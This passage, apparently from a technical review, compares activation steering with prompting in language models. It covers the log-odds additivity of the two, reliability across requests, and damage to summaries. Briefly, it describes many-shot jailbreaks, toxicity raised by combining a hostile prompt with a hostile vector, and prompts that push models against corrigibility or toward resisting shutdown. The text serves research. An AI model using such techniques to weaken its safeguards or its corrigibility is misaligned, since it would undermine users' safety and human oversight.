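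| Vector, 3.2 | 5.72 | 5.55 | 2.86 | 4.06 | 97 and 91 |
| Vector, 3.9 | 6.19 | 6.01 | 2.39 | 4.49 | 72 and 77 |

The last column gives the gratitude experiment first. In that experiment, no single vector strength reproduces the writing task's effect on both gratitude and elevation. The vector matches the writing task on gratitude at a strength of about 2.7, but interpolating between the neighbouring rows puts elevation there at about 4.8, more than a point above what the writing produces. A strength of 1.8 matches on elevation but barely changes gratitude. In the other experiment, even the weakest strength overshoots the writing task on both measures, though Fan did not try anything below 1.8.

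In the arm with no vector, leaving out the writing task alone raised fatigue to 2.65, nearly the primed level. The fatigue questions refer to recalling and describing an event, which had not happened in this arm. Without this comparison, the change in questionnaire scores would have been attributed to the vector.

The "in control" vector, which pushes in the opposite direction, also had an unwanted effect. It lowered the twins' desire for predictability from 5.29 to 4.73, though the writing task does not reliably change this attitude.

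At the highest dose, more than a fifth of the replies in each experiment contained no usable set of ratings, even after retries. The averages in the bottom row therefore describe only the twins whose replies were usable. *Representation Without Control* (2026) also reports unusable replies in a study of simulated risk-taking, where the model had to answer with exactly two whole numbers. At one strong setting, between 46 and 106 of every 216 replies did not follow that format, depending on which other model had written the prompts.

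Fan concludes that steering can replace the writing task on some measures but not others, and recommends calibrating the strength separately for each outcome. That is sound advice, but it removes much of the reason for using a vector, because calibration requires running the writing task first, and a twin that needs different strengths for gratitude and elevation is no longer in one emotional state. The study covers one small model, and Fan chose the strengths after a pilot with three twins, so the matching strength of 2.7 is approximate. The vectors contain some of the wording of the writing instructions as well as the emotion.

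### Good on average, wrong on some inputs

A vector can match an instruction's average effect and still fail on many individual requests. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards 36 behaviours using contrastive activation addition. They measured how far the vector shifted the log-odds towards the intended answer on each of 500 two-choice test questions per behaviour.

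On average the vectors moved the model toward the intended answer, but on about a third of the questions they moved it away. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable. The average effect can be positive even when many questions move the wrong way. For example, if two-thirds of questions gain 1.0 in log-odds and the rest lose 0.5, the mean change is +0.5.

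Some of these shifts in the wrong direction would be too small to change the answer. Braun and colleagues also didn't measure how consistent a written instruction is on the same questions, so their result doesn't show that prompts are more dependable.

They found two properties of the training data that predict which behaviours a vector will steer reliably. One is agreement in direction among the activation differences that the vector averages. When they point roughly the same way, the average represents most of them. When they scatter, it represents hardly any. The other is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the vector, which the discriminability index measures:

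d′ = (mean with the behaviour − mean without it) / typical spread within each group

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes from the same evidence that some behaviours do not correspond to a single linear direction in the model's activations.

Bas and Novak looked for a similar relationship across their 50 behaviours and found none (the correlation was −0.045). They measured the gap between positive and negative examples without dividing it by the spread. A wide gap helps little if the groups are so spread out that they overlap.

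Clean separation isn't enough either. In Fan's data, a simple classifier perfectly distinguished priming texts from control texts at every layer tested, yet the resulting vectors still overshot. Those texts also differ in topic and in the wording of the instructions, so a classifier could separate them using features other than emotion. The paired answers in Braun and colleagues' main tests differ only in the answer, so separation probably predicts the behaviour better there.

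*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a different check, which tests whether the model's own output layer can decode the concept from the activations at the layer to be steered. Across 24 families of concepts, steering tended to be stronger when the concept was easier to decode. The reasoning is that an added vector affects the next word largely through the output layer. If the activations represent a concept in a form that the output layer doesn't decode, adding the concept's direction does little.

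These checks help a developer choose which behaviours to steer, but they don't identify which requests a vector will backfire on. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which the similarity of difference vectors had almost no correlation (−0.034) with how steering affected individual samples.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a test, on 512 problems, of vectors meant to push a model towards correct arithmetic reasoning. The vectors fixed some answers and made others wrong, with no consistent gain. Applying them at more points in the solution changed more answers, and most of the additional changes were for the worse.

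The prompt and the vector may reach the same success rate on different requests. Deleting the instruction would then lose the cases that only the instruction handled, and keeping both might save some of them. A developer who plans to delete an instruction should therefore compare the prompt and the vector on each request as well as on average.

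## A formula for the joint effect, and a test on system prompts

A developer who uses both an instruction and a steering vector needs to predict their joint effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, derives a formula for it from Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. However, the prompts in that paper contained worked examples of a behaviour, not instructions to show it. An earlier experiment on Llama 2 tested combinations of steering and system prompts, and its results show how far the formula extends to instructions.

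### What the examples contribute

The model's output depends on how far it favours a concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, over its complement c′, which covers every other way of answering. With x for the examples in the prompt, Bayes' rule gives:

log-odds of c = ln[p(c)/p(c′)] + ln[p(x|c)/p(x|c′)]

The first term is the prior, which measures how strongly the model favours c before it reads any examples. The second term compares how well c and c′ explain the examples. The formula applies as long as the model's outputs vary as if this sum determined them, whether or not the model has beliefs in the human sense.

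In the experiments, every example shows the answer that the persona would give. Each one therefore fits c and counts against c′. If they all counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Earlier studies of long prompts had found that later examples matter less, with the model's error on the nth example falling roughly as A/n^α. Adding this up over N examples gives approximately:

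A × (1 + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α) ≈ γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α)

In this formula, m is the steering strength and α is the discount on later examples. If α is 0.5, for instance, a prompt needs four times as many examples to provide twice the evidence.

### What steering contributes

For steering, the formula uses the linear rule described earlier, in which a strength of m adds a·m to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. The rule follows if a weighted sum of the activations gives the log-odds of the concept. In practice a steering vector only approximates the concept's direction, so Bigelow and colleagues estimate the constant a from the data. The full formula is:

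log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

p = σ(log-odds) = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds))

Here b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. One equation in the paper has extra minus signs inside σ, which would make the behaviour less likely as examples are added. The version above omits them, which agrees with the rest of the derivation and with the results.

Because the term a·m doesn't depend on the examples, Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the prior. If they are right, a given steering strength should shift the log-odds by the same amount at every N, which can be tested. If steering instead made each example more persuasive, the formula would need a term such as m × N^(1−α), and the vector's effect would grow with the length of the prompt.

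The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues gives the same rule without relying on the idea of belief. In that model, steering multiplies the probability of each token by e^(mM) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. M measures how much more likely the token is after text that contains the concept than after text that doesn't. The log-odds between two tokens therefore shift by m times the difference in their M values, regardless of the prompt. When many tokens can express a concept, the shift in the concept's total log-odds depends on the prompt. So even in theory, the effects add exactly for a choice between "Yes" and "No" but not for free text.

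### The crossover point

The model is equally likely to show the behaviour or not when the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples at which this happens:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, which makes the final exponent 2. Without steering, N* = (4/0.5)² = 64 examples. At m = 1 it falls to (3/0.5)² = 36, and at m = −1 it rises to (5/0.5)² = 100. The table shows the probability of the behaviour for the same values.

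| Examples in the prompt | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 36 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 256 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Moving from m = 0 to m = 1 adds exactly 1 to the log-odds in every row, but it raises the probability by 3 percentage points with no examples, 23 points with 64 examples and 1 point with 256. A developer who tested the vector only on short prompts, or only on very long ones, would conclude that it hardly works. Near the crossover, a small change in either control changes the behaviour a great deal.

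Negative steering delays the crossover but doesn't prevent it. With these values, the model still produces the behaviour 95% of the time at m = −1 when the prompt contains 256 examples. Many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, exploit this accumulation of evidence.

The number of examples that steering replaces also varies. Raising m from −1 to 0 replaces 36 examples, raising it to 1 replaces another 28, and raising it to 2 replaces another 20. At m = 4 the crossover reaches zero, so the model needs no examples.

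### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism (the "dark triad"), moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 statements, and the model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would say each one. "Yes" fits the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half.

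The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and proceeded as follows:

1. Build a steering vector for each persona by contrastive activation addition, and add it at layer 12, where steering had the largest effect.
2. Vary the number of examples from 0 to 128 in 25 steps, and vary the steering strength as well.
3. For each combination, draw 100 random sequences of examples, each followed by a random question, and average the probability of the answer that fits the persona.
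4. Fit a, b, γ and α to these averages. Each persona has 725 averages, from 29 strengths and 25 numbers of examples.
5. Repeat the fit ten times, each time leaving out a few neighbouring strengths, and predict the averages for the strengths left out.

The held-out predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, averaged over the five personas. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The formula did about as well on two other models of similar size, with correlations of 0.98 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 on Gemma-2-9B, although Qwen's crossover points were harder to predict (0.91). It also reached 0.98 on Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

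These results are strong for a four-parameter formula, but the test is easier than it looks from the correlations. The strengths left out of the fit mostly lie between strengths it includes, so the formula is usually interpolating. It is also never tested on a new persona, because each persona has its own four parameters. Many of the averages are close to 0 or 1, and any curve that rises at about the right place will correlate well with them. A more direct test of additivity would be to add the m × N^(1−α) term and check whether its coefficient is near zero.

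### Where the formula breaks down

The relationship between steering strength and log-odds is roughly linear only within a limited range. On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula holds for strengths from −3 to 3 for the dark triad and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two personas. Outside these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer returns to 50%, even with very long prompts.

At such strengths the output depends almost entirely on the vector. A model that ignores its prompt gives the same mix of "Yes" and "No" to every statement, and because each answer fits the persona half the time, it scores 50% on average. A score of 50% can mean either that the two controls balance or that the output no longer depends on the question.

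The formula also failed on phi-4-mini, where steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the concepts non-linearly, or that their method of building vectors may have missed the right direction.

Behaviours the model already tends to show were harder to predict. For a set that included interest in science, interest in music and the desire to create allies, the correlation fell to 0.87.

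The derivation covers a choice between a concept and its complement. In one extra test with three possible answers, the model had to learn from examples that the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings. The correlation was still 0.96, but the steering ran along a single direction, from the normal labels to the swapped ones, so the test was close to a two-way choice. A formula with one concept and one steering term also cannot describe how steering affects related concepts. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model towards sadness also changes how strongly it represents anger.

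### Replacing the examples with an instruction

A system prompt has no N, since it usually states the desired behaviour once. The natural extension is to replace γN^(1−α) with a constant s, the amount by which the instruction changes the log-odds:

log-odds = a·m + b + s

The data of Bigelow and colleagues don't settle whether the extended formula works, and examples and instructions are not interchangeable. In early trials on Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found that giving the model a few examples changed its behaviour less than a system prompt did. They therefore used system prompts in their main comparison, the one that can test the formula.

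Llama 2 13B Chat answered 50 two-choice questions for each of seven behaviours. The system prompt encouraged the behaviour, discouraged it or was left out, and the steering strength was −1, 0 or +1 at layer 13. Each prompt was about a sentence long. For corrigibility, the encouraging prompt described the model as always willing to be corrected, and the discouraging one instructed it never to let its user change it. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. Each cell lists the results for the discouraging prompt, no system prompt and the encouraging prompt, in that order.

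| Behaviour | Vector subtracted (−1) | No vector (0) | Vector added (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.21, 0.20, 0.28 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.34 | 0.43, 0.39, 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.32, 0.45, 0.54 | 0.53, 0.57, 0.79 | 0.59, 0.83, 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42, 0.42, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.54, 0.52 | 0.68, 0.78, 0.87 |
| Myopic reward (preferring rewards now) | 0.41, 0.44, 0.48 | 0.43, 0.49, 0.81 | 0.52, 0.66, 0.94 |
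| Survival instinct | 0.28, 0.28, 0.29 | 0.26, 0.35, 0.52 | 0.54, 0.63, 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.55, 0.56, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.63, 0.67 | 0.57, 0.60, 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.41, 0.56, 0.82 | 0.74, 0.78, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.86, 0.92 |

A high score in the survival row seems to mean that the model accepts shutdown, the opposite of what the row's name suggests. The prompt "for" survival instinct tells the model that it is happy for people to turn it off, and the sample replies with the vector added accept being unplugged. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, because the prompt and the vector push in the same direction.

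### When the prompt and the vector agree

On corrigibility, for example, the score with neither control is 0.57, or 0.28 in log-odds. The prompt alone gives 0.79 (1.32 in log-odds) and the vector alone gives 0.83 (1.59), so the prompt adds 1.04 and the vector adds 1.30. Adding both to the starting point gives 2.63, which converts back to 0.93, the same as the observed score. Adding the gains in percentage points instead would have predicted 105%.

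The next table does the same for every combination of prompt and vector. Each cell gives the prediction, then the observed score.

| Behaviour | Both for | Prompt against, vector for | Prompt for, vector against | Both against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.39, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.28 | 0.20, 0.21 |
| Corrigibility | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.81, 0.59 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.41, 0.32 |
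| Hallucination | 0.77, 0.87 | 0.73, 0.68 | 0.40, 0.47 | 0.35, 0.42 |
| Myopic reward | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.60, 0.52 | 0.78, 0.48 | 0.38, 0.41 |
| Survival instinct | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.53, 0.54 | 0.44, 0.29 | 0.20, 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.64, 0.63 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.57 | 0.53, 0.55 |
| Refusal | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.87, 0.82 | 0.51, 0.41 |

These predictions come from applying the log-odds rule to averages published by Panickssery and colleagues, who didn't make the predictions themselves. The averages have no error bars, but if the probabilities for individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.3, each average has a standard error of about 0.04, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

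When the prompt and the vector both favour the behaviour, the prediction is off by 3 percentage points on average. It is within one point for corrigibility, coordination with other AIs and survival instinct. These results support additivity, but only the corrigibility result clearly favours adding log-odds over adding percentage points. Adding percentage points would predict 0.51 for coordination and 0.80 for survival instinct, both within 3 points of the observed scores. The two scales give very different predictions only near 0 or 1.

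The scores for myopic reward and hallucination are higher than predicted. The gap for myopic reward is 4 points, which could be noise, but the gap for hallucination is 10. The hallucination prompt seems to do nothing by itself, since the score only falls from 0.54 to 0.52. With the vector on, the same prompt raises the score from 0.78 to 0.87, an effect that a developer who tested the prompt alone would miss.

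With the prompt and the vector together, refusal is 0.92, below both the predicted 0.97 and the 0.95 that the prompt reaches alone. Taken literally, this means the two controls oppose each other even though they share a goal. But a drop of 3 points is small for 50 questions, and the prompt had left the vector very little room to help.

The formula fits the sycophancy row well, but the row is almost uninformative because the vector lowers the score whether it is added or subtracted. The problem is probably with this vector or model, not with sycophancy itself. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, used the same kind of vector on Gemma-2-9B without a system prompt. At the better of two strengths in each direction, it raised sycophancy from 0.53 to 0.72 and lowered it to 0.35. Their hallucination vector, however,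 raised the hallucination score only from 0.29 to 0.30, while the one for Llama 2 raised it from 0.54 to 0.78.

The Llama 2 scores also conflict with the a·m term, even without a system prompt. If log-odds were linear in m, strengths of +1 and −1 would have equal and opposite effects. For corrigibility, adding the vector raises the log-odds by 1.30, but subtracting it lowers them by only 0.48. For coordination with other AIs, the figures are 0.82 and 0.12. For refusal, subtracting has the larger effect, at 1.02 compared with 0.55 for adding. The predictions in the table avoid this problem because they use the measured effect of each strength, so they test whether the effects of the vector and the system prompt add, not whether steering is linear.

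### When they disagree

The average error rises to 6 points when the prompt opposes the behaviour and the vector favours it. The rule is still accurate for survival instinct (0.53 predicted, 0.54 observed) and refusal (0.83 for both), but it overestimates corrigibility, predicting 0.81 when the observed score is 0.59.

This failure would be easy to miss if the prompt and the vector were tested separately. Used alone, the prompt against corrigibility looks weak, lowering the score only from 0.57 to 0.53. But it cuts the log-odds increase from the vector by about four-fifths, from 1.30 to 0.24. The hallucination prompt also seems to do little alone but matters once steering is on.

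*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) provides some evidence that a different kind of steering would lose less of its effect when the prompt opposes it. With a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour, its non-linear method beat ordinary vector addition by 9.6 points on corrigibility, 11.0 on hallucination and 8.9 on myopic reward. Vector addition may therefore be weak against such prompts partly because it adds the same vector regardless of the activations.

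The largest errors, 11 points on average, occur when the prompt favours the behaviour and the experimenters subtract the vector. On its own, the prompt for myopic reward raises the score from 0.49 to 0.81. Subtracting the vector as well lowers it to 0.48, but the rule predicts 0.78. The score for survival instinct falls to 0.29 instead of the predicted 0.44, and the score for corrigibility to 0.54 instead of 0.70. In these cases, subtracting the vector removes most of the prompt's effect, although it does little without a prompt.

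One possible reason is that the two controls add in the residual stream, but the later layers convert the sum to log-odds along a curve that flattens at the low end. If the prompt acts like adding a multiple of the steering vector, its effect on corrigibility matches a steering strength of about 0.8. Subtracting the vector at strength 1 leaves a net strength of −0.2. Interpolating between the scores measured without a prompt then predicts about 0.55, and the observed score is 0.54. The same calculation for survival instinct predicts 0.32, which is closer to the observed 0.29 than the log-odds rule's prediction.

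This account doesn't explain why almost none of the myopic prompt's effect remains after the subtraction. The prompt has a larger effect than one unit of the vector, so part of it should remain. The account also doesn't explain why the prompt against corrigibility blocks the vector so effectively.

Averaging over the 50 questions may also cause some of these gaps. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the questions on myopic reward split into two groups that respond differently to steering. A single average for that behaviour describes neither group well.

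### The same test on forty behaviours

Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the averaging problem. They averaged the log-odds between the two answers to each question instead of the probabilities. If the effects of a prompt and a vector add on each question, they also add in this average.

They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the average log-odds. The slope corresponds to *a* in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. This slope is still a common measure of how well a vector works, as in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026).

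If the effects of the prompt and the vector add, changing the prompt should move the line up or down without changing its slope. Tan and colleagues checked this on 40 behaviours by adding short statements for or against the behaviour, such as one telling the model that it believes humans are watching it. They put some of these statements before the user's question, and in some tests the system prompt and the user's message contradicted each other.

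Behaviours with steep slopes under the original prompt also tended to have steep slopes under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But rank correlation measures only the order of the slopes, and they were lower on average under the new prompts, particularly for Qwen. The vectors therefore still worked but usually added less than their full effect.

Part of the loss comes from using a vector under a different prompt from the one it was built with. Tan and colleagues compared each transferred vector with one built under the new prompt, after scaling both to the same length. The transferred vector tended to do worse when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, though the relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The directions of the two vectors also differed more when the behaviour changed more,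 and this relationship was much stronger (−0.63 and −0.86). An instruction can thus change which direction in activation space best represents a behaviour, whereas the formula assumes one fixed direction for each concept.

Building the vector with the final system prompt already in place may not make it more effective. When Bigelow and colleagues built a vector for psychopathy with examples of the persona in the prompt, its direction also changed sharply after the first example. But the new vectors had a weaker effect than the one built without examples when all were scaled to the same length. Examples that already produce the behaviour may leave less of a difference for the vector to capture, and a strong instruction could do the same. Comparing vectors built with and without the final prompt, at several strengths and with that prompt in place, would show which works better for a particular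 model.

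## Steering and prompting toward the same goal in free text

The Llama 2 experiments measured how the model chose between two fixed answers. In free text, a vector can also affect factual accuracy and readability, not just the target behaviour. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested prompts, vectors and their combination on writing summaries.

### Summaries with a prompt or a vector

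Braun and colleagues tried to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries written by thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised messenger conversations in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten, usually with 250 texts per setting.

Their neutral prompt asked only for a summary, and the other prompts added a phrase such as "using simple and easy to understand language". The vectors for sentiment, toxicity and readability were differences of means over 100 pairs of contrasting texts. Each of the 50 topics had its own vector, built from 49 pairs. They varied the steering strength from −5 to 5 and scored the results with automatic measures.

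The table gives average scores for Llama-3.2-1B on news articles. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, toxicity from 0 to 1, and reading level is a US school grade. For reading level, "for" and positive strengths mean simpler language.

| Property | Vector, −2 | Vector, −1 | Prompt against | Neutral | Prompt for | Vector, +1 | Vector, +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
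| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading level | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1 the vector does about as well as the prompt on topic and sentiment, and at strength 2 it shifts both much more. The prompt is better at making the language more complex. When the vector is used to simplify the language, the reading level rises again between strengths 1 and 2, and its spread across summaries nearly doubles, probably because the text is damaged.

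### Using both at once

The combined condition paired positive steering strengths with the encouraging prompt, negative strengths with the discouraging prompt, and zero strength with the neutral prompt.

With the matching prompt in place, steering strengths of 0.5 and −0.5 moved Gemma-3-12B's average sentiment to about 0.5 and −0.5. Without the prompt, reaching those averages took strengths of about 1.5 and −1.5. Combining the prompt and the vector also changed topic and readability more than the vector alone did. For one article about the US debt limit, Llama-3.2-3B wrote that the country was "close to causing a big economic problem" with the simple-language prompt and a strength of 1, and that it was "precipitating a global economic calamity" with the complex-language prompt and a strength of −1.

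The combination's advantage shrank as steering strength increased. In the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the prompt and a weakly applied vector together produced most of the shift in sentiment, and stronger steering added little. Some saturation is unavoidable because the scale ends at 1, and the vector alone already brings Llama-3.2-1B to 0.79 at strength 2.

### How the text fails as strength rises

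Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. First, the model invents facts that suit the steered property. In its unsteered summary of one article, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that people had criticised the airline Finnair over flights across Ukraine. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

In a manual check of 25 summaries per setting, unsteered Llama-3.2-1B made 4 statements that contradicted the article. With the sentiment vector it made 10 at strength −1.5 and 9 at 1.5, and with the readability vector it made 7 and 5. Llama-3.1-8B made 1 without steering, and 3 and 4 with the sentiment vector. These counts are too small to establish any single comparison, but they fit the plausible explanation that a cheerful summary of a grim article has to change the content, while a simpler summary only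 has to change the wording.

At higher steering strengths, the model repeats words associated with the vector. For example, strong steering away from toxicity left Llama-3.2-1B repeating "and" along with words such as "positive" and "supportive". *From Geometry to Behavior* traces a similar collapse to the word "Imagine", whose direction made up about a tenth of the length of the paper's vector for analogies. The word dominated the output at strengths above 2 until the experimenters removed its direction from the vector.

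Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, also point out that repetitive text can appear fluent when quality is measured by perplexity, as is common. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and it can be low for repetitive text. In their tests, the share of distinct words matched judgments of fluency more closely than perplexity did.

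Braun and colleagues place the serious damage above strength 2, but their ratings show it starting at a lower strength. They had a language model rate 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the article and for fluency. Each cell below gives the rating at the negative strength, then at the positive one.

| Strength | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| ±0.5 | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.99 |
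| ±1 | 0.89, 0.92 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| ±1.5 | 0.72, 0.84 | 0.72, 0.69 |
| ±2 | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.38, 0.45 |
| ±5 | 0.33, 0.37 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Quality holds up to a steering strength of about 1 and then drops quickly. Fluency falls further than faithfulness, which doesn't fit the order of the two stages very well. This may be because the summaries seem to come from readability steering, which causes fewer invented details than sentiment steering. The study doesn't state whether the prompts changed along with the strength in this test.

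The limit also depends on the model. With the cleaned analogy vector, Gemma-2 models did best at strength 1 and collapsed at 1.5 and above, while Qwen-2.5 models were still improving at 2. Developers therefore can't assume that a strength that is safe for one model is safe for another.

### What the combination costs

At the same steering strength, adding the prompt increases both the effect and the damage. When steering for topic, the combination does little harm below a strength of 1, but at higher strengths the summaries resemble the human-written references even less than with the vector alone. When steering for sentiment, the damage is small but noticeable. Readability control has a mild effect at moderate strengths. Simpler language uses a smaller vocabulary and so repeats more words, which means a drop in word variety isn't always damage.

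Combining steering with a prompt is useful because it requires less steering strength. Gemma-3-12B reached the same sentiment at a strength of 0.5 with the prompt as at 1.5 without it. The lower strength could preserve much more fluency, which is at least 0.97 at 0.5 and only about 0.7 at 1.5 in the ratings above. Those ratings come from a different test, so they give only a rough estimate of the difference.

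It is less clear whether the combination reduces invented facts. A weaker vector should help if excessive strength causes them, but if the cause is the conflict between the article and the requested sentiment, any method that reaches the same sentiment may produce just as many. Braun and colleagues counted contradictions for steering but not for prompting or the combination. One of their examples suggests the risk remains. In its neutral summary, Llama-3.1-8B described a burger named after the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović as a tribute. With the negative prompt and a strength of −1, it called the burger "a cynical attempt to capitalize" on the player's fame.

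The study also tested switching the vector off at tokens where the activations had already passed the average for positive examples. On Gemma-3-4B, this reduced the damage but weakened the control. The rule, like the threshold in *DIAL*, might suit hybrid control, but the study reports it only for steering.

### Toxicity

Toxicity departs from the pattern because neither steering nor prompting works well alone. The models' safety training seems to suppress toxic text until the steering strength reaches about 1.5 or 2, where the summaries break down into repeated insults. The prompt alone produces toxic summaries in a small minority of cases. With both, Llama-3.2-3B wrote much more toxic summaries at moderate strengths, and the text did not break down completely. Braun and colleagues judge the loss of quality unacceptable at strengths of 1.5 and above.

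This effect looks far more than additive, but it may be only additive in log-odds. Suppose a model writes toxic text 0.1% of the time, and each control multiplies the odds by 20. Either one alone raises the rate to about 2%, which evaluators could easily mistake for failure in a test on 250 articles. Together they multiply the odds by 400 and raise the rate to about 29%. A safety team that tests a hostile prompt and a hostile vector separately could therefore underestimate their combined effect, even if the two don't interact.

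The study couldn't test the more common goal of reducing toxicity, because the unsteered summaries contained almost none. Macocco and colleagues tested it with prompts that provoke toxic replies, and steering worked better than an instruction to avoid toxicity. Instructions worked better than steering for adding a concept. They didn't combine steering with instructions, but their results suggest that a vector can contribute more when the goal is to keep something out of the text.

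### Model size and the choice of property

In the summarization study, steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, and the two were about equal in large ones. Both became more effective as models grew, but prompting improved more. Prompting for a particular topic had no effect in Llama-3.2-1B but worked in the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Larger models also stayed coherent at steering strengths that ruined the text of smaller ones.

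Combining steering with prompting also worked better in larger models. For readability, much of the combined effect in these models appeared between a steering strength of zero and the first step on either side, which is where the prompt changed. This suggests that the instruction accounts for more of the effect as models grow.

Macocco and colleagues found the opposite trend for steering, which became less effective as models grew. It was also much weaker in instruction-tuned models than in their base models. Model family doesn't explain the disagreement, since both studies include Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. But Macocco and colleagues added specific concepts such as colours, and they intervened throughout the network, while the other study intervened in the middle and later layers.

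Sentiment and readability may also be unusually easy to steer. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing styles on two models. Vectors worked best for styles that affect the whole text, such as a formal tone, and poorly for rhyme or screenplay format. Many vectors that worked on short questions lost much of their effect on emails and especially on summaries. For styles that vectors steer poorly, an instruction probably has to contribute more of the effect, though Subbiah and colleagues didn't test the combination.

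### Personality

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) combined steering with prompting on fourteen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards and away from five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models described what they would do in everyday situations, such as seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog, and GPT-5.1 rated each reply for the trait from 1 to 5.

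For each trait, the experimenters averaged the model's activations over 500 short first-person statements that express the trait and 500 that express its opposite. The vector is half the difference between the two averages, so a strength of 1 is comparable across layers. They applied the vector only to the reply, trying every layer and raising the strength in steps until the text stopped being fluent. The prompts came from Personality Prompting, an established method, and the hybrid combined these prompts with the best vector.

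Their steerability score combines both directions:

Φ = (1/5) × Σ (μ₊ + 6 − μ₋)

Here μ₊ is the average rating when steering towards a trait, μ₋ is the average when steering away from it, and the sum runs over the five traits. The maximum score is 10. A method with no effect scores 6, because the two averages are then equal.

The hybrid beat both the prompt and the vector in all 13 models compared, by 5.6% to 21.9% over the prompt and by 3.3% to 26.7% over the vector. Blas and colleagues left out a fourteenth model, Gemma-3-1B, because the search found only one usable setting for it, for raising agreeableness. The vector alone beat the prompt in 11 of the 13 models, and the prompt won in Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-27B.

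The next table includes the models where the hybrid gained least and most over the prompt. The last column roughly estimates what the hybrid would score if the effects of steering and prompting simply added. The estimate treats each score as a share of the range from 2 to 10 and adds the effects in log-odds, starting from a score of 6.

| Model | Prompt | Vector | Both | Both, if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
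| Gemma-3-27B | 9.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.1 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

The hybrid comes close to these estimates, so its gain over the better control may be small mostly because ratings can't exceed the top of the scale. But ratings aren't probabilities, and an average over five traits doesn't show how close each trait is to its limit.

Blas and colleagues tuned only the vector, so their comparison between the prompt and the vector favours the vector, as in AxBench. They may also have understated how well the hybrid works, because they kept the strength that worked best without the prompt, and the best strength is often lower with an instruction in place. The replies were at most 64 tokens long, too short to show damage that builds up over a long text. Steering one trait also shifted the others.

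### What the summaries leave open about additivity

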